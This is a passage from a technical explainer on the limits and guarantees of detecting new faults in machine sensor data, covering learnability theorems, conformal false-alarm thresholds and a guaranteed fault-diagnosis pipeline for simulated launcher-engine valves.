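If one recording in 1,000 comes from a new fault, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 0.0999%, which is only slightly below the 0.1% error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

The construction also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. The counterexample uses a very simple family of detectors (VC dimension 1), each of which accepts every value from 0 to 1 except one.

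### With and without a fixed sample size

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if engineers can calculate in advance how many recordings are enough for any domain in the space. It is non-uniformly learnable if the training method always eventually stops and succeeds, but the number of recordings it needs depends on the domain and has no upper limit known in advance.

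For example, suppose a machine runs in K equally common modes that produce very different recordings, and the detector flags any mode absent from training. After n training recordings, the expected false-alarm rate is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 10 modes, 50 recordings bring it down to 0.5%. With 1,000 modes, it is still 95% after 50 recordings and takes about 4,600 to reach 1%. The number of recordings needed to reach a given rate grows without limit as K increases, so no fixed number is enough for every K. An engineer can plan how many recordings to collect only if they know an upper limit on K, such as 1,000.

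The table shows what Garov and Chaudhuri prove under different assumptions. The last column interprets each assumption for a machine.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | Meaning for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No | No recording of a new fault could also come from a familiar condition |
| Separation by more than a known distance | Yes | If the spread of familiar data has a known limit | Every new fault changes the features by more than a known amount |
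| No overlap, and either density is smooth | Yes | If the spread of familiar data has a known limit | Familiar recordings become rarer gradually towards the edge, or a new fault's recordings vary |
| No overlap, and familiar data fill a convex region with a continuous density | Yes | Not with two or more features | Anything between two familiar recordings is also familiar |

With a known separation τ, the detector can accept every recording within τ of a training recording and flag the rest. No new fault comes that close, so the detector never misses one, and more training data reduce the false alarms. If the data have d features and a spread of at most R, the following number of recordings is enough for a false-alarm rate of ε:

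N = (M/ε) log(M/ε), where M = (2√d · R/τ)ᵈ

For a 1% false-alarm rate and a spread ten times the separation, N is about 900,000 with two features and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. Real recordings usually fill only a small part of the feature space, so a much smaller N may be enough in practice, but this guarantee does not rely on this.

A new fault can't be concentrated in a tiny gap if its density is smooth. With one feature, suppose the density can change by at most C per unit of distance. In a gap of width w, the density must be zero at both ends, so the gap can hold at most Cw²/4 of the fault's recordings. If C is 100, a gap that holds the whole fault must be at least 0.2 wide, and a modest number of familiar readings would reveal it. A sensor that sticks at one exact value violates the smoothness assumption.

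Engineers can instead assume that the familiar density is smooth, but they still have to rule out overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri mention the normal distribution as a typical smooth density. It covers every possible value, so any new fault would overlap with it.

Convexity is also doubtful for many machines. A pump that runs well at low and high speeds may resonate at a speed in between. A diagnoser's familiar data include several known faults, and a recording halfway between recordings of two of these faults may come from neither.

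All these theorems concern the worst domain in the space. Real faults are not chosen to defeat a detector, so a detector can work well without a guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be one reason practical methods do better than the theory predicts.

### Mild faults

Mild faults are the hardest case for a guarantee based on separation. A crack starts at zero length, so its recordings start within any distance τ of the healthy ones. If each millimetre of growth shifts one feature by 0.2 and τ is 1, the guarantee covers only cracks longer than 5 mm. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on how fast the crack grows and how long it can get before the machine fails.

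A fault can produce sensor data that overlaps with healthy data even when its physical cause is clearly distinct. Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues simulated electric valves for space-launcher engines in *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes* (2026). On their scale, a healthy motor's inductance was between 90 and 110, while a faulty one's was between 75 and 85 or between 115 and 125. These ranges don't overlap, but in a projection of the sensor features, 93.9% of the inductance faults fell inside the region that contains 95% of healthy data. A friction fault overlapped almost as much.

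The detector missed more than 60% of both faults across several settings, and increasing the number of features from 64 to 128 made little difference. An engineer who knows that a fault greatly changes a physical quantity therefore still has to check that the sensors respond to the change.

### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

A guarantee on false alarms is much easier to obtain because it concerns only familiar data. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into statements with a known error rate, slightly adjusts the quantile rule described earlier. Engineers sort the scores of n familiar recordings that they did not use for training and set the threshold at position

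k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is now the false-alarm rate the engineers will accept. The ranking argument for a threshold at the highest validation score also applies here, so the next familiar recording scores above this threshold with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α.

The position k cannot be larger than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 99 calibration recordings. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score. With 98, k would be 99, but there is no 99th score, so the detector can keep the guarantee only by never raising an alarm. With 10,000, the threshold is the 9,901st score, one place higher than under the simple quantile rule.

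Engineers can also express the rule as a p-value, the share of the n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. According to *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), flagging images with a p-value below α keeps the false-positive rate on normal images at or below α.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one set. With 99 recordings and a 1% target, about 37% of calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate above 1%, and about 5% give one above 3%. An engineer who uses the highest score as the threshold needs 299 independent recordings to be 95% confident that their own set gives a rate of at most 1%.

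The ranking argument requires the calibration recordings and the next familiar recording to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Recordings made in winter are not exchangeable with one made in summer if temperature affects the sensor. FLARE's false-alarm rate rose for a similar reason when its data source changed.

A new bearing raises the same problem, because thousands of windows from old bearings are not exchangeable with a window from a new one. Engineers could instead take one score per bearing, such as its highest, and apply the formula to those scores. The University of Ottawa dataset has 20 bearings, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could guarantee for the next healthy bearing would be 1/21, or 4.8%.

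The false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit how many new faults the detector misses. If the score were a random number, the threshold would still keep false alarms at 1%, and the detector would catch 1% of the examples of any new fault. Suppose instead that familiar scores follow N(0,1) and a new fault's scores have a higher mean but the same spread. With the same 1% guarantee, recall is 95% if the mean is higher by 4, 37% if it is higher by 2 and 3% if it is higher by 0.5.

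Conformal methods can also produce a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (Mei and Li, 2025) compares such sets with predefined lists of normal and fault labels to decide whether a machine is faulty. When a diagnoser uses prediction sets to name faults, the guarantee does not cover unseen types, because the diagnoser has no label for them.

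### Guarantees in fault-diagnosis pipelines

Basora and colleagues built a pipeline with guarantees at three stages. It first rejects unfamiliar recordings, then detects faults in the rest, and finally gives each detected fault a set of possible labels. They believe nobody had previously studied guarantees of this broader kind in machine health monitoring.

A procedure called learn-then-test sets the thresholds. It treats each candidate threshold as missing the target unless the calibration data provide strong enough evidence otherwise. Suppose the target is at most 10% false alarms, and a threshold flags 4 of 50 familiar recordings. The observed rate is 8%, but a true rate of 10% would produce four or fewer false alarms 43% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to accept the threshold. One false alarm in 50 would be much stronger evidence, because a true rate of 10% would produce at most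 one only 3% of the time.

Trying many thresholds gives more chances of accepting a bad one by luck, so the procedure also corrects for the number of tests. The result is a guarantee of the form

P(true error rate ≤ target) ≥ 1 − δ

Basora and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so each guarantee holds with at least 90% confidence for the calibration set they used. The table shows their targets and the average results on two test sets.

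| Stage | Target | Results | Data covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unfamiliar recordings | At most 10% false alarms | 5% and 4% | Familiar recordings |
| Detecting faults | Precision of at least 90% | 94% and 93% | Healthy valves and eight known faults |
| Detecting faults | Recall of at least 70% | 80% and 73% | Eight known faults |
| Naming faults | True label in the set at least 90% of the time | 99% and 99% | Known faults already detected |
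| Naming faults | At most 20% wrong labels in the set | 18% and 18% | Known faults already detected |
| Catching unfamiliar recordings | None | 89% and 89% | None |

The 89% in the last row is only a measured result, from three synthetic classes with nine recordings each. Basora and colleagues made all three by adding the same constant to existing signals, changing the sign in one class and adding a slow trend in another. The 89% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so at least one run must have caught only about two thirds of the synthetic recordings, or fewer.

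The study excluded the inductance and friction faults from the evaluation because they overlapped too much with healthy data to meet the targets. Testing the pipeline on them would have been more realistic, because both would be unseen fault types on a real engine. The study does not report how often the first stage would reject them.

Even for known faults, the guarantees hold only on average. The detector met its 70% recall target overall but missed 51% and 69% of dry-friction faults on the two test sets. The precision figure also reflects simulated data in which most recordings were faulty. With one faulty recording in 100, the same 80% recall and 6% false-positive rate would give a precision of about 12%. Basora and colleagues say engineers would need to recalibrate the thresholds before using the system. They also note the labelling guarantee is only approximate, because they calibrated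 it on several segments from each recording, and those segments may not be independent.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, used the conformal threshold with α set to 1%. It applied the threshold to windows of 100 readings that started every 10 readings, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their data. The paper acknowledges that this overlap breaks the conditions for the guarantee.

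A false-alarm rate of 1% per window can also mean a much higher rate per recording. Each recording in the main dataset had about 2,650 windows, so evenly spread false alarms would affect about 26 windows per recording. The actual false alarms were concentrated in recordings of one known fault, where the detector flagged at least one window in 9 of 60 recordings. It flagged no windows in the recordings of healthy valves or the other two known faults.

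The earlier system caught every recording in its synthetic classes, which the group had made with the same changes to the signals. The newer system has a stronger guarantee on false alarms but caught fewer such recordings. The comparison is not exact because the two systems use different features and were trained on different sets of faults, but it illustrates why a guarantee on familiar data is a poor basis for choosing a detector of new faults.

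A similar argument that ranks fault types instead of recordings could give a guarantee on recall. Engineers would withhold k fault types from training and find, for each one, the highest threshold at which the detector still catches 80% of its recordings. They would then set the alarm at the lowest of those thresholds. If the next fault type were exchangeable with the k withheld ones, the chance of catching less than 80% of its recordings would be at most 1/(k + 1), or 5% with 19 types. However, the false-alarm rate could be far too high, because the hardest type to detect would determine the threshold. The way people discover faults also makes it doubtful that the next type would be exchangeable with the known ones.
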